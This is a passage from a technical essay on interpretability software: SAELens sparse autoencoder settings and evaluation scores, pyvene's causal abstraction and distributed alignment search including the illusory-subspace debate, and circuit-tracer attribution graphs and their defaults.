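Others have adopted this format without the rest of the library. *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders* packages each autoencoder for SAELens, though its makers trained them with their own code. Users of other formats can write a loader to convert them. The shared format is therefore evidence of a convention about files, but not of agreement among its users on how to train or judge an autoencoder.

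### What happens when a setting doesn't match

The settings are mostly a record. The library doesn't enforce them when a user passes activations directly to an autoencoder, which accepts any array of the right width. The example on SAELens's introductory page passes in random numbers, and the autoencoder encodes and reconstructs them.

Matching widths are weak evidence that an autoencoder is attached to the right activations. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 numbers at every layer, and so does z once SAELens joins the 64 numbers from each of the 12 heads into one vector. An autoencoder for z will therefore run on the residual stream without an error. HuggingFace's list of hidden states is also easy to misindex because it starts with the embeddings. In a deeper model, entry 12 is the stream entering `blocks.12`, and entry 13 is the stream leaving it. It is good practice to specify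 the numbering, as the OLMo release does.

A mismatch in scale can turn features on or off. One of SAELens's normalisation options multiplies every activation by a single factor, √d divided by the average length of the activations, where d is the number of components. Suppose that GPT-2 small's activations at some layer have an average length of 277. Since √768 is 27.7, the factor is 0.1. Now take a feature with a bias of −0.5 whose input weights give 3 on an unscaled activation, and ignore b_dec:

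- With scaling, the score is 0.1 × 3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the feature is inactive.
- Without scaling, the score is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, so the feature is strongly active.

The scaling factor must be estimated separately for each layer because activation lengths vary between layers. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* illustrates this variation for GPT-2 small. SAELens can also fold the factor into the autoencoder's weights, so that the autoencoder takes unscaled activations. A user who then scales the activations by hand applies the factor twice.

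Processing a model's weights can also affect whether an autoencoder works. SAELens' *Usage Guide* recommends loading models without TransformerLens's old default processing, which "may break your SAE", but the guide gives no measurement of the effect. According to the guide, most autoencoders were trained on unprocessed activations, so the advice would be wrong for one trained on processed activations.

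The record can be unreliable. According to SAELens' *Releases* (2025), version 6.13.1, released in October 2025, fixed the option to prepend a start-of-text token when the user also tells SAELens not to join separate texts into one passage. For an autoencoder trained with both options before then, `cfg.json` could list a start-of-text token that the training passages lacked. Two weeks earlier, version 6.12.3 had corrected how SAELens converts older TopK autoencoders when loading them. The release notes don't describe how either error affected results, so anyone who used these features with earlier versions would have to rerun the analysis to find out.

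### Reading features or replacing the activation

A researcher can use an autoencoder just to read which features are active, which doesn't change the model's output. SAELens can also splice the autoencoder into the model, so that later layers receive the reconstruction â instead of the original activation a. The model's output then changes even if the researcher edits no feature, because the reconstruction is imperfect.

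The library includes an optional error term, e = a − â, to prevent this. With the term on, later layers receive â + e = a until the researcher edits a feature, so any change in the output comes from the edit. Without it, the change also includes the effect of the reconstruction error. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the original model, 3.0 with the autoencoder spliced in, and 2.6 after a feature is also set to zero. Comparing the last run with the original model gives an effect of 0.9, but removing the feature accounts for only 0.4 of it.

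SAELens leaves the error term off by default, and the guide's nnsight example removes ten features and passes on the reconstruction without adding the error term. A researcher who copies that example should compare the result with a run with the autoencoder in place and all its features intact.

### Three common scores

Researchers who publish an autoencoder usually report how many features it uses, how well it reconstructs activations and how much using it worsens the model's performance. SAELens has code to measure all three.

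L0 is the number of active features, meaning nonzero entries in f, averaged over tokens. The average depends on which tokens are included. One example in SAELens's guide includes every position, while another leaves out the first, where activations are often unusual. If the first of ten positions has 900 active features and the other nine have 60 each, L0 is 144 with the first position and 60 without it.

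L0 can also differ from the number in the settings. A BatchTopK autoencoder keeps a fixed average number of features per token, say 100, within each training batch. SAELens saves it in a form that instead applies a fixed threshold to each feature, so a user can run it on a single prompt. On new text, the average number of active features may then be above or below 100.

Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction captures. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that always gives the average activation scores 0.

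Loss recovered compares the model's loss, which is the average of −log p for the correct next token, in three conditions:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) ÷ (L_zero − L_clean).

L_clean is the loss of the unchanged model, L_SAE is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and L_zero is the loss with the activation replaced by zeros. Suppose these are 3.0, 3.3 and 12.0. The autoencoder then recovers 8.7 ÷ 9.0, or 97%, of the loss that zeroing the activation adds. Even at this high score, the 0.3 rise in loss means that the probability of the correct token typically falls by 26%, since e^−0.3 is 0.74.

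The score is high partly because replacing activations with zeros raises the loss so much. *How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance* recommends comparing with the average activation instead. It calls the two baselines conceptually very similar, but they can give different scores. If the loss with the average activation is 8.0, the same autoencoder recovers 4.7 ÷ 5.0, or 94%. Reporting the 0.3 rise in loss alongside the percentage would avoid the problem, because the rise doesn't depend on the baseline.

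### Two formulas for explained variance

Explained variance has caused more confusion than the other scores. Let x_n be the activation for token n, x̂_n its reconstruction and μ the average activation. One formula adds up the errors and the variation before dividing:

EV = 1 − Σ‖x_n − x̂_n‖² ÷ Σ‖x_n − μ‖².

The other divides for each token and then averages over the N tokens:

EV = 1 − (1/N) Σ (‖x_n − x̂_n‖² ÷ ‖x_n − μ‖²).

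StefanHex, a researcher on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that SAELens and the benchmark SAEBench were using the per-token formula. An example with four tokens shows how much the two formulas can differ.

| | Tokens 1 and 2, each | Tokens 3 and 4, each |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from the average | 100 | 1 |
| Squared error | 10 | 0.5 |
| Error as a share of distance | 10% | 50% |

Dividing the totals gives 1 − 21 ÷ 202, or 90%. Averaging the four shares gives 1 − 0.3, or 70%. If tokens 3 and 4 each had a squared distance of 0.1, each would have an error of 500%. Averaging the shares would then give −155%, while dividing the totals would still give 90%. Miller and colleagues found the same problem in circuit faithfulness, where dividing on each prompt before averaging produced extreme scores.

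The discrepancy affected at least one public comparison. StefanHex had tested a much simpler method, which replaces each activation with the nearest of a fixed set of cluster centres. The method seemed to explain up to 90% of the variance, which autoencoders matched only with more than 100 active features. But the clustering scores used the formula based on totals, while the autoencoder scores, taken from Neuronpedia, used the per-token formula. StefanHex withdrew the claim and corrected the results.

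StefanHex calculated both versions of the formula for a range of autoencoders on two layers and found that the scores for unexplained variance were roughly proportional within each layer, although the ratio differed between layers. A ranking of autoencoders for the same activations would therefore probably stay the same if the formula changed, but comparisons between layers or with scores from somebody else's code might not hold.

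Commenters on the finding disagreed about whether the per-token formula was a bug or an alternative definition. The formula's critics have the better argument, since an average of ratios isn't a share of the total variance and has no lower limit. StefanHex contacted SAEBench's developers about changing the formula or reporting both versions, and expected to do the same for SAELens. A paper that reports explained variance should state the formula, because the name alone doesn't show which one was used. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) states its formula, which is based on totals, and calls it R².

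SAELens's developers have changed other parts of the evaluation code. An early changelog entry reads "fix mse calculation", referring to the mean squared error, but doesn't describe the mistake. Until version 6.14.2, in October 2025, evaluations run from Python could use different defaults from those run on the command line, so two researchers with the same autoencoder and library version could have obtained different results without changing any setting.

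### How much the scores matter

*SAEBench* grew out of doubts that the usual scores measure anything useful. It evaluates more than 200 autoencoders on eight measures, including practical tasks such as making a model forget specific information. Its abstract reports that gains on the usual scores don't reliably lead to better practical performance. Correcting the formula for explained variance would make published numbers comparable, but wouldn't make them a reliable guide to practical performance.

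SAEBench works with autoencoders from SAELens and with any other object that can encode, decode and supply a few settings. Its results also depend on software versions. SAEBench's *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders* directs anyone who wants to reproduce the paper's numbers to a separate copy of the code with every dependency fixed to a specific version. Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* (2024) lists results from December 2024 and January 2025 as separate releases, so a quoted SAEBench score should include the release.

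### The split from TransformerLens and the current back-ends

The code that Meyer removed from TransformerLens 2.0 in spring 2024 included HookedSAETransformer, a class for splicing autoencoders into a model. SAELens's changelog records the addition of the class to SAELens. The move separated the two projects' code, but SAELens still depended on TransformerLens to run models and name hook points.

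That dependence has since weakened. Version 6 of SAELens, from July 2025, separated the training of autoencoders from the code for language models, so a researcher can now train one on a vision model, for example. For language models, users have several options:

- HookedSAETransformer runs models through the older TransformerLens class and attaches an autoencoder at the hook point in its settings.
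- SAETransformerBridge does the same with TransformerLens 3.0, and supports models such as Gemma 3 that the older class lacks. The guide labels it a beta feature.
- With HuggingFace models or nnsight, users extract the activations themselves and pass them to the autoencoder.

The last option requires users to translate hook names. The residual stream after GPT-2's second layer is `blocks.1.hook_resid_post` in TransformerLens and the output of `transformer.h.1` in HuggingFace. Some releases include the HuggingFace name in their settings. Users also have to account for the fact that HuggingFace changed what a layer returns. The guide's HuggingFace examples check for this change, but its nnsight examples take `output[0]` without checking, which can now select only the first prompt.

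For models that both TransformerLens classes support, SAELens's developers recommend HookedSAETransformer because it is more mature. But it is built on HookedTransformer, which Larson plans to remove. Users who upgrade TransformerLens would then have to move to the newer class, which leaves weights unprocessed by default. For most autoencoders, this would remove the mismatch that SAELens's developers now warn about.

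## Causal abstraction as written into pyvene

Researchers who use causal abstraction propose an algorithm that could solve a task and then test whether the network contains the algorithm's variables. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders work in the opposite order, finding features first and then asking what they might mean. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) developed the first approach into a general theory. Six of the eight people who wrote the pyvene paper also worked on the theory, and the library's vocabulary comes from it.

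### When an algorithm describes a network

Geiger and colleagues treat both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. In a network, the variables are the activations, and the weights determine the rules. The algorithm, or high-level model, has only a few variables, so a person can follow it.

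Take the task of adding three numbers, a, b and c. One algorithm first computes s = a + b and then s + c. To claim that a network works this way, a researcher has to supply an alignment, which has two parts:

- Each variable of the algorithm gets its own group of activations. Groups can't overlap, and some activations may belong to no variable.
- For each group, a rule translates the activations into a value of the variable, for example by specifying which activations mean s = 9.

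The algorithm is a correct description if intervening on the network and intervening on the algorithm always lead to matching results. Geiger and colleagues write this as

τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i)),

where L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. Solve gives the values of all variables after the model has run, τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's, and ω translates the intervention. The equation must hold for every intervention that has a counterpart in the algorithm.

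The usual test is an interchange intervention, which needs a base input and a source input. Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6):

1. On the base, the algorithm computes s = 3 and returns 6.
2. On the source, it computes s = 9.
3. If we run the base again but set s to 9, it returns 9 + 3 = 12.

The researcher then uses activation patching to make the same swap in the network, copying the activations aligned with s from the source run into the base run. If the alignment is right, the network's output changes from 6 to 12, as predicted before the swap.

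One successful swap doesn't identify the algorithm. A network that computed b + c first would also return 12 if we swapped that sum, because 1 + 11 = 12, and so would one that computed a + c first. Every number in the source is 3 larger than in the base, so swapping the sum of any two adds 6 to the output. With the source (4, 5, 7), swapping a + b still gives 12, but swapping either of the other sums gives 13. Researchers therefore need many pairs of inputs, chosen so that rival algorithms would produce different outputs.

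Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. It is a looser test than the equation because it checks only the final output, not the intermediate variables. When each base input is also its own source, the swaps change nothing, and IIA is how often the network and the algorithm agree.

Geiger and colleagues demonstrate a perfect score on a network whose weights they set by hand. The network takes two pairs of shapes and outputs true if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. With three shapes there are 81 inputs and 6,561 combinations of base and source for each variable, so they could check every combination. A language model has too many possible inputs for this, so its IIA is always an estimate from a sample of prompts.

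### What a pyvene configuration specifies

For IOI, one simple algorithm has a single intermediate variable, which records whether the repeated name came first or second at the start of the sentence. The algorithm then returns the other name. The following pyvene code, adapted from Wu and colleagues' examples, tests whether the residual stream after layer 8 of GPT-2 small holds this variable:

```python
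import pyvene as pv

_, tokenizer, gpt2 = pv.create_gpt2()

config = pv.IntervenableConfig({
    "layer": 8,
    "component": "block_output",
    "intervention_type": pv.VanillaIntervention,
})
pv_gpt2 = pv.IntervenableModel(config, model=gpt2)

base = "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for"
source = "When Mary and John went to the store, John bought flowers for"

outputs = pv_gpt2(
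    base=tokenizer(base, return_tensors="pt"),
    sources=tokenizer(source, return_tensors="pt"),
    unit_locations={"sources->base": 12},
)
```

The configuration specifies where and how to intervene, and the call supplies the two inputs and the position of the token, here the final "for".

The algorithm predicts "John" after the patch, although "Mary" is the right answer to both prompts. The repeated name came second in the source, and the second name in the base is "Mary", so the algorithm excludes "Mary" and returns the other name. If the patch simply copied the source's answer, the output would not change. Because the predicted answer differs from the right answer to either prompt, this is a much more demanding test than checking whether a patch has some effect.

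Several of the theory's definitions have a direct counterpart in the library.

| In the theory | In pyvene |
|---|---|
| Interchange intervention | `VanillaIntervention` with a base and a source |
| Values from several sources | Several interventions in parallel mode |
| Recursive interchange intervention, which takes a value from a run that was itself patched | Several interventions in serial mode |
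| Distributed interchange intervention, which swaps a direction instead of whole neurons | `RotatedSpaceIntervention` and its variants |

To illustrate serial mode, Wu and colleagues insert the activation for "language" into a run on "The capital of Italy is". They then insert an activation from that altered run into a run on "The capital of Spain is". "Italian" is among the five most likely next words in the final output.

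However, a configuration covers only the network side of causal abstraction. The code above doesn't include the order of names or the expected answer "John". The researcher brings in the algorithm later, when deciding which outputs count as correct. Two people could therefore use the same configuration file to test different algorithms.

With general hooks, such as those in TransformerLens, a user can make the same swap in a few lines without thinking of it as a test of an algorithm. pyvene's format suits causal abstraction but doesn't require it. The library can also replace activations with zeros, add noise to them, steer a model's output or collect activations for a probe, all without an algorithm to test. Wu and colleagues themselves used it to reproduce the main result of the ROME paper in about 20 lines.

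### Learning where a variable is

`VanillaIntervention` replaces whole activations or chosen neurons, so it can isolate a variable only if the variable has neurons of its own. Suppose instead that a network adding three numbers stores s = a + b and c in two neurons as

n₁ = 0.8s − 0.6c and n₂ = 0.6s + 0.8c.

On the base (1, 2, 3), s and c are both 3, so the neurons hold 0.6 and 4.2. On the source (4, 5, 6), s is 9 and c is 6, so they hold 3.6 and 10.2. If later layers recover s and c and add them, swapping the first neuron gives an output of 6.6 and swapping the second gives 14.4. Neither matches the 12 that the algorithm predicts, even though the network computes s.

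The variable s lies along the direction v = (0.8, 0.6). To swap only that direction, we use

h_patched = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v,

where h is the list of neuron values and v has length one. The term in brackets is 9 − 3 = 6, so the neurons change from (0.6, 4.2) to (5.4, 7.8). Later layers then recover s = 9 and c = 3, and the output is 12.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by training:

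1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables and a place in the network.
2. Choose how many dimensions the variable may occupy.
3. For many pairs of base and source, use the algorithm to work out the output that should follow the swap.
4. Train a rotation of the activations so that swapping the chosen dimensions produces those outputs. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. Measure IIA on new pairs.

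In pyvene, the user changes the intervention type to `LowRankRotatedSpaceIntervention`, sets the number of dimensions and writes a short training loop. The library learns an orthogonal matrix, which may reflect the activations as well as rotate them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) note in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that allowing reflections doesn't affect what the method can find.

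### The dispute over illusory subspaces

DAS rewards any direction that produces the predicted outputs, whether or not the network normally uses it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that DAS can therefore create an "interpretability illusion". Their example is a network that has three hidden neurons and returns its input unchanged. For an input x, the neurons hold (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first neuron plus 2 times the second plus the third.

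The first neuron is disconnected because its value varies but never affects the output. The second is dormant, which means it could affect the output but is 0 for every input. Only the third carries the input to the output. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two neurons, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, although the patch leaves the third neuron unchanged. The patch uses the difference in the disconnected neuron to activate the dormant one.

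To look for this in GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find directions that encode the order of the names in IOI. They searched the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to matter little, and the residual stream after that layer. They then removed the part of each direction that later components can't read and patched again. Much of the MLP's activation space is unreadable because its output matrix reduces 3,072 numbers to 768. For the residual stream, they removed the part that the three name mover heads can't read.

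| Patched | Decrease in logit difference | Predictions switched (IIA) |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, readable part of the direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, readable part of the direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

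A decrease above 100% means the model on average scores the other name higher. Without its unreadable part, the MLP direction loses most of its effect, while the residual stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective MLP direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They present the residual stream direction as a success and don't reject DAS.

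Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend the method in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. All but one of them also worked on pyvene. They object to the word "illusion" because a direction that changes the output when patched reflects something real about how the network represents information. They also make three narrower arguments.

The first is that Makelov and colleagues' test rejects directions it should accept. In the toy network, the third neuron is the obvious right answer. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and removing the unreadable part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). According to Wu and colleagues, patching along what remains raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so 80% of the effect is lost.

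This calculation leaves the shortened vector with a length of about 0.45, but the formula for patching a direction requires a length of one. Rescaling it gives roughly (0, 0.89, 0.45). The hidden values then become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so no effect is lost. Wu and colleagues expect in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this example it removes the loss. The toy network still doesn't show that the test works, because the readable part of the illusory direction rescales to the same vector, so the illusory direction would pass too. The network has a single output number and therefore only one readable direction. A real MLP has up to 768 readable dimensions, so the test can tell directions apart there.

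Their second argument concerns the metric. They regard an IIA of 4% as a failure to find anything, so a researcher who relied on IIA would never have accepted the MLP direction. They also show that the logit difference can fall by a large fraction when the output barely changes. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the prediction stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended their metric by arguing that several components often perform a task together, so three that each remove half of the logit difference would together switch the answer.

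Wu and colleagues' own IOI results give some support to Makelov and colleagues on this point. Applying DAS to each head in layer 8 separately gave an IIA of 0% every time. Heads 8.6 and 8.10, which Wang and colleagues had identified as carrying this information, stayed below 20% together. Leaving either out of the full set, though, reduced IIA more than leaving out any other head. Wu and colleagues conclude that the information is spread across the heads. That may be right, but IIA counts only switched predictions, so a head that alone produced a third of the change needed to switch a prediction would also score zero.

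The third argument is about training. In their study of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues trained each MLP direction on a single pair of facts, and found directions that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction will probably not work for other facts, and that the algorithm behind it is trivial, since it just returns the source's answer. This criticism is fair, and it is relevant to pyvene's own documentation. Wu and colleagues' code for DAS also uses one pair, with Spain as the base, Italy as the source and "Rome" as the target. The code shows a single training step to explain the syntax, but someone who only repeated that step would be running the kind of experiment that Wu and colleagues criticize.

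The two groups agree more than their exchange suggests. Using DAS in pyvene, Wu and colleagues obtained an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP, close to Makelov and colleagues' figures. Both groups generated prompts with the same script but published separate code, so the match is reasonable evidence that the results don't depend on one implementation. Sutter and colleagues' bibliography also lists Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, as an author of the 2024 version of Makelov and colleagues' paper. Anyone using DAS on an MLP would do well to repeat the patch without the unreadable part, whatever they call a direction that fails that test.

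### Can any algorithm fit any network?

Sutter and colleagues raise a more fundamental problem. The theory lets a researcher transform activations before looking for variables in them, and DAS limits the transformation to a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction contains no such limit. They prove that, without one, any algorithm can be aligned perfectly with any network under five assumptions:

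1. The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
2. Every layer keeps enough information to distinguish any two inputs.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

Informally, the second assumption means that each activation uniquely identifies its input. A flexible enough transformation can use this to compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, then choose an activation that makes the network give that output. The transformation is then computing the algorithm itself, so a perfect IIA gives no information about how the network solves the task.

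The proof shows only that such a transformation exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one. They replaced the rotation with a small reversible neural network and tested Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters on IOI. IIA reached 100% in models with random weights, which can't do the task. The theorem's fifth assumption excludes this case, so the experiment is at least as worrying as the proof. The trained transformation could also align the algorithm with the two smallest models, which don't learn IOI even with full training.

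In the largest model, which begins to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, the most flexible transformation had an IIA near 100% throughout training, but the IIA of rotations rose roughly in line with the model's own accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end. Sutter and colleagues say they are inclined to take this as support for the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store concepts along directions, but that they can't justify the inference formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may do part of the task themselves.

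The best defence of causal abstraction comes from one of Sutter and colleagues' own additional experiments. When the test prompts contained names that hadn't appeared in training, the flexible transformation had a low IIA, apparently because it had learned something about particular names instead of a general variable. Makelov and colleagues tested their residual stream direction on new names, objects and sentence templates, and it still switched the answer in 74.8% of cases. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that testing on new names would catch many empty alignments. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network would be another easy check.

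Such checks don't settle how flexible a transformation should be. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same argument about how complex a probe should be and didn't resolve it. Researchers who allow any transformation can confirm any algorithm, while those who allow only rotations may miss variables that a network stores in some other way, and there is evidence that some exist.

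In pyvene, the intervention type largely determines which parts of a network can be treated as holding causal variables. `VanillaIntervention` on selected neurons treats the neurons themselves as the units that hold variables, while the three trainable types that Wu and colleagues describe all look for directions. Users can write a custom type with a more flexible transformation, but most will presumably start with what the library offers. The restriction that keeps the theory from being empty therefore comes from the software and the linear representation hypothesis, and a user who sees only the type's name in a configuration may not realise that it sets this restriction.

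### Does using pyvene mean accepting the theory?

Zeroing an MLP's output or collecting activations with pyvene commits a researcher to no more theory than doing the same with a hook. An ordinary interchange intervention adds little, since many researchers patch activations just to see whether a component matters. DAS requires more theory, because its users need an algorithm that predicts the output of each swap before they can train anything, and they have to assume that a variable occupies one or a few directions. This makes DAS more like one of Fujimura's packages, in which a technique and a theory spread together. Users can still treat these as working assumptions for one experiment. They accept the theory's main claim only if they conclude from a high IIA that the network implements the algorithm.

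Geiger and colleagues take a broader view of causal abstraction, using it to describe activation patching, circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and steering. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) likewise presents mechanistic interpretability as aiming, in practice, at approximate causal abstraction. If they are right, TransformerLens users have been testing causal abstractions for years without calling them that. The theory's fit with what researchers do supports the theory, but it is weak evidence that the researchers believe it, just as a linguist can describe people's sentences with rules that the speakers have never heard of and might dispute.

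Using distributed alignment search (DAS) does not imply support for the theory of causal abstraction, as the method's critics show most clearly. Makelov and colleagues trained directions with DAS, and Sutter and colleagues wrote their own version of it and reported interchange intervention accuracy throughout, both to show how DAS results can mislead. Counting every paper that uses the method as support for the theory would therefore overstate that support.

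## Attribution graphs and Neuronpedia as a shared format for evidence

Unlike DAS, attribution graphs don't require a candidate algorithm, so researchers can use them without a good guess about how a model reaches an answer. Each graph covers one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, and its arrows show their direct effects on one another and on the next token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that circuit-tracer and Neuronpedia use. Neuronpedia gives every graph a web address, so researchers can link to one as evidence for a claim about a model.

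### From a prompt to a graph

The first step is to replace the model's MLPs with something easier to read. A sparse autoencoder doesn't explain how an MLP produced an activation. A transcoder reads an MLP's input and predicts its output, with a layer of sparse features in between. A per-layer transcoder does this for one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output there and at every later layer:

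a_l = JumpReLU(W_enc,l x_l)

ŷ_l = Σ_(k ≤ l) W_dec,k→l a_k

Here x_l is the residual stream at layer l, a_l the feature activations and ŷ_l the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalises both errors and active features.

Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. When they ran the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs, its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. They excluded easy prompts, on which the model was more than 80% confident, but a replacement that disagrees with the original on half of the tested prompts is still a poor guide to it.

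They therefore build a corrected stand-in for the original model on each prompt, called a local replacement model. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, the numbers its normalisation layers divide by, and the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction, then hold all of these fixed. The local replacement model's output has to match the original's exactly on that prompt, because the recorded differences make up for whatever the transcoders missed. The match is therefore no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

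With attention and normalisation frozen, the direct effect of a source feature s on a target t is a simple product:

A_(s→t) = a_s w_(s→t), where w_(s→t) = Σ_l d_(s,l)ᵀ J_l e_t.

The source has activation a_s and writes the vector d_(s,l) at layer l. The target reads the residual stream with the vector e_t. The matrix J_l carries a vector from the source's position to the target's through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The sum runs from the source's layer through the layer before the target's. All the edges into a feature add up to its score before the threshold.

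The graph has nodes for input tokens, features, output logits and errors. An error node represents what the transcoders failed to reconstruct at one layer and position, and has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. Attention heads are not nodes, because J_l already includes their effects. A graph for IOI would therefore contain no node for head 9.9.

### A small example and two scores

Take an invented graph for "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", with a single feature for Texas:

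| Target | Edge from "Dallas" | Edge from Texas feature | Edges from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas feature | 3 | | 1 | 4 |
| Logit of "Austin" | 1 | 6 | 3 | 10 |

The Texas feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 1.5 on the logit, so its edge is 6. To measure influence, Ameisen and colleagues divide the absolute value of each edge by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into the same target. "Dallas" supplies 10% of the logit's input directly. It also supplies 75% of the Texas feature's input, which in turn supplies 60% of the logit's, so this path adds 60% × 75% = 45%, for a total of 55%. Errors supply the other 45%. In a larger graph, the sum over paths of every length is N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I, where N is the matrix of normalised edges.

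The replacement score is the share of influence that begins at input tokens instead of errors, which is 0.55 here. The completeness score is the share of each node's direct input that doesn't come from errors, averaged over nodes in proportion to their influence on the output. The logit has a share of 0.7 and a weight of 1, and the Texas feature has a share of 0.75 and a weight of 0.6, so completeness is (0.7 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6) ÷ 1.6 = 0.72. Completeness is the more lenient score because tracing the answer back to "Texas" counts toward it even though an error partly explains why that feature was active.

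Both scores ignore the signs of edges, so two edges of 6 and −6 each count as a large influence in the graph, even though they cancel out in the model.

A full graph can have millions of edges, so the algorithm prunes it. It ranks nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top ones that account for 80% of the total influence, then keeps the edges that account for 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves about one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges. Pruned features count as errors in the scores, so pruning the Texas feature from the example would reduce the replacement score from 0.55 to 0.10.

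Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes. Researchers label each feature after reading the texts that activate it, and they group features with similar roles into "supernodes". Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that worked well enough, so they grouped the features by hand.

### Testing a graph by intervention

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so conclusions drawn from it about the original model need testing. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph had one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for a final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same and the last digit became 8, the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the remaining 9 twice. By the same reasoning, reversing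 the features for a final 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91.

Such tests leave the researcher considerable freedom. Setting features to zero often has little effect, so Ameisen and colleagues multiply them by negative numbers, in one case −5. They typically try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. They also freeze attention during the test, which nearly guarantees that a direct edge will pass and leaves only the later links in a chain at risk of failing. If A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A will reduce B almost by construction, so the informative result is the effect on C.

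Their broader tests suggest that graphs are useful for generating hypotheses about short chains. On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between its effect on later features and its influence in the graph. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

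### What circuit-tracer sets by default

circuit-tracer reduces all this to a few lines:

```python
from circuit_tracer import ReplacementModel, attribute

model = ReplacementModel.from_pretrained("google/gemma-2-2b", "gemma")
graph = attribute(model, "The capital of the state containing Dallas is")
```

The user has to choose a model, a set of transcoders and a prompt. Hanna and colleagues list defaults for most of the rest.

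| Setting | Default | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Target tokens | The most likely next tokens, up to 95% of the probability or 10 tokens | A single target gives a graph for one answer |
| Feature nodes | At most 7,500 | A lower limit leaves out more features on long prompts |
| Node threshold | 0.8 | A higher value keeps more nodes |
| Edge threshold | 0.98 | A higher value keeps more edges |
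| Back-end | TransformerLens | nnsight runs more models, but more slowly |
| Patching method | Iterative | Constrained patching blocks knock-on effects within the chosen layers |

The node threshold has the best measurements. For a prompt that ends in an unfinished acronym, Ameisen and colleagues report:

| Node threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
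| 0.8 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

They call their choice of thresholds "arbitrary" and explain that they wanted graphs small enough to read, which is a sensible reason but not one based on how the model works. circuit-tracer's command line then adopted both values as defaults. The example code in Hanna and colleagues' paper uses an edge threshold of 0.95 instead, so two users who follow different official instructions will draw different graphs of the same computation.

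There are no comparable measurements for the choice of target tokens. In Hanna and colleagues' Dallas example, the five most likely tokens have a combined probability of 65%, and the fifth has 3.6%. Ten tokens can therefore cover at most 83%, so the graph reaches its 10-token limit before it reaches the 95% threshold. "Austin" has 44%, so much of the graph's weighting concerns other words. Users can instead choose a single token or the difference between two logits. The difference would suit IOI better because it excludes features that favour both names equally.

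The limit on features matters for long prompts. Claude 3.5 Haiku's largest transcoder averages 235 active features per token, and at that rate a graph would reach a limit of 7,500 after about 32 tokens.

The default patching method, iterative patching, is harder to justify as a test of a graph. Constrained patching calculates the altered MLP outputs once and holds them fixed up to a chosen layer. Iterative patching lets features in those layers respond to the change, so errors can accumulate as the transcoders repeatedly encode and decode. Ameisen and colleagues consider constrained patching the better check on a graph's edges, and Hanna and colleagues use it for their own Dallas experiment.

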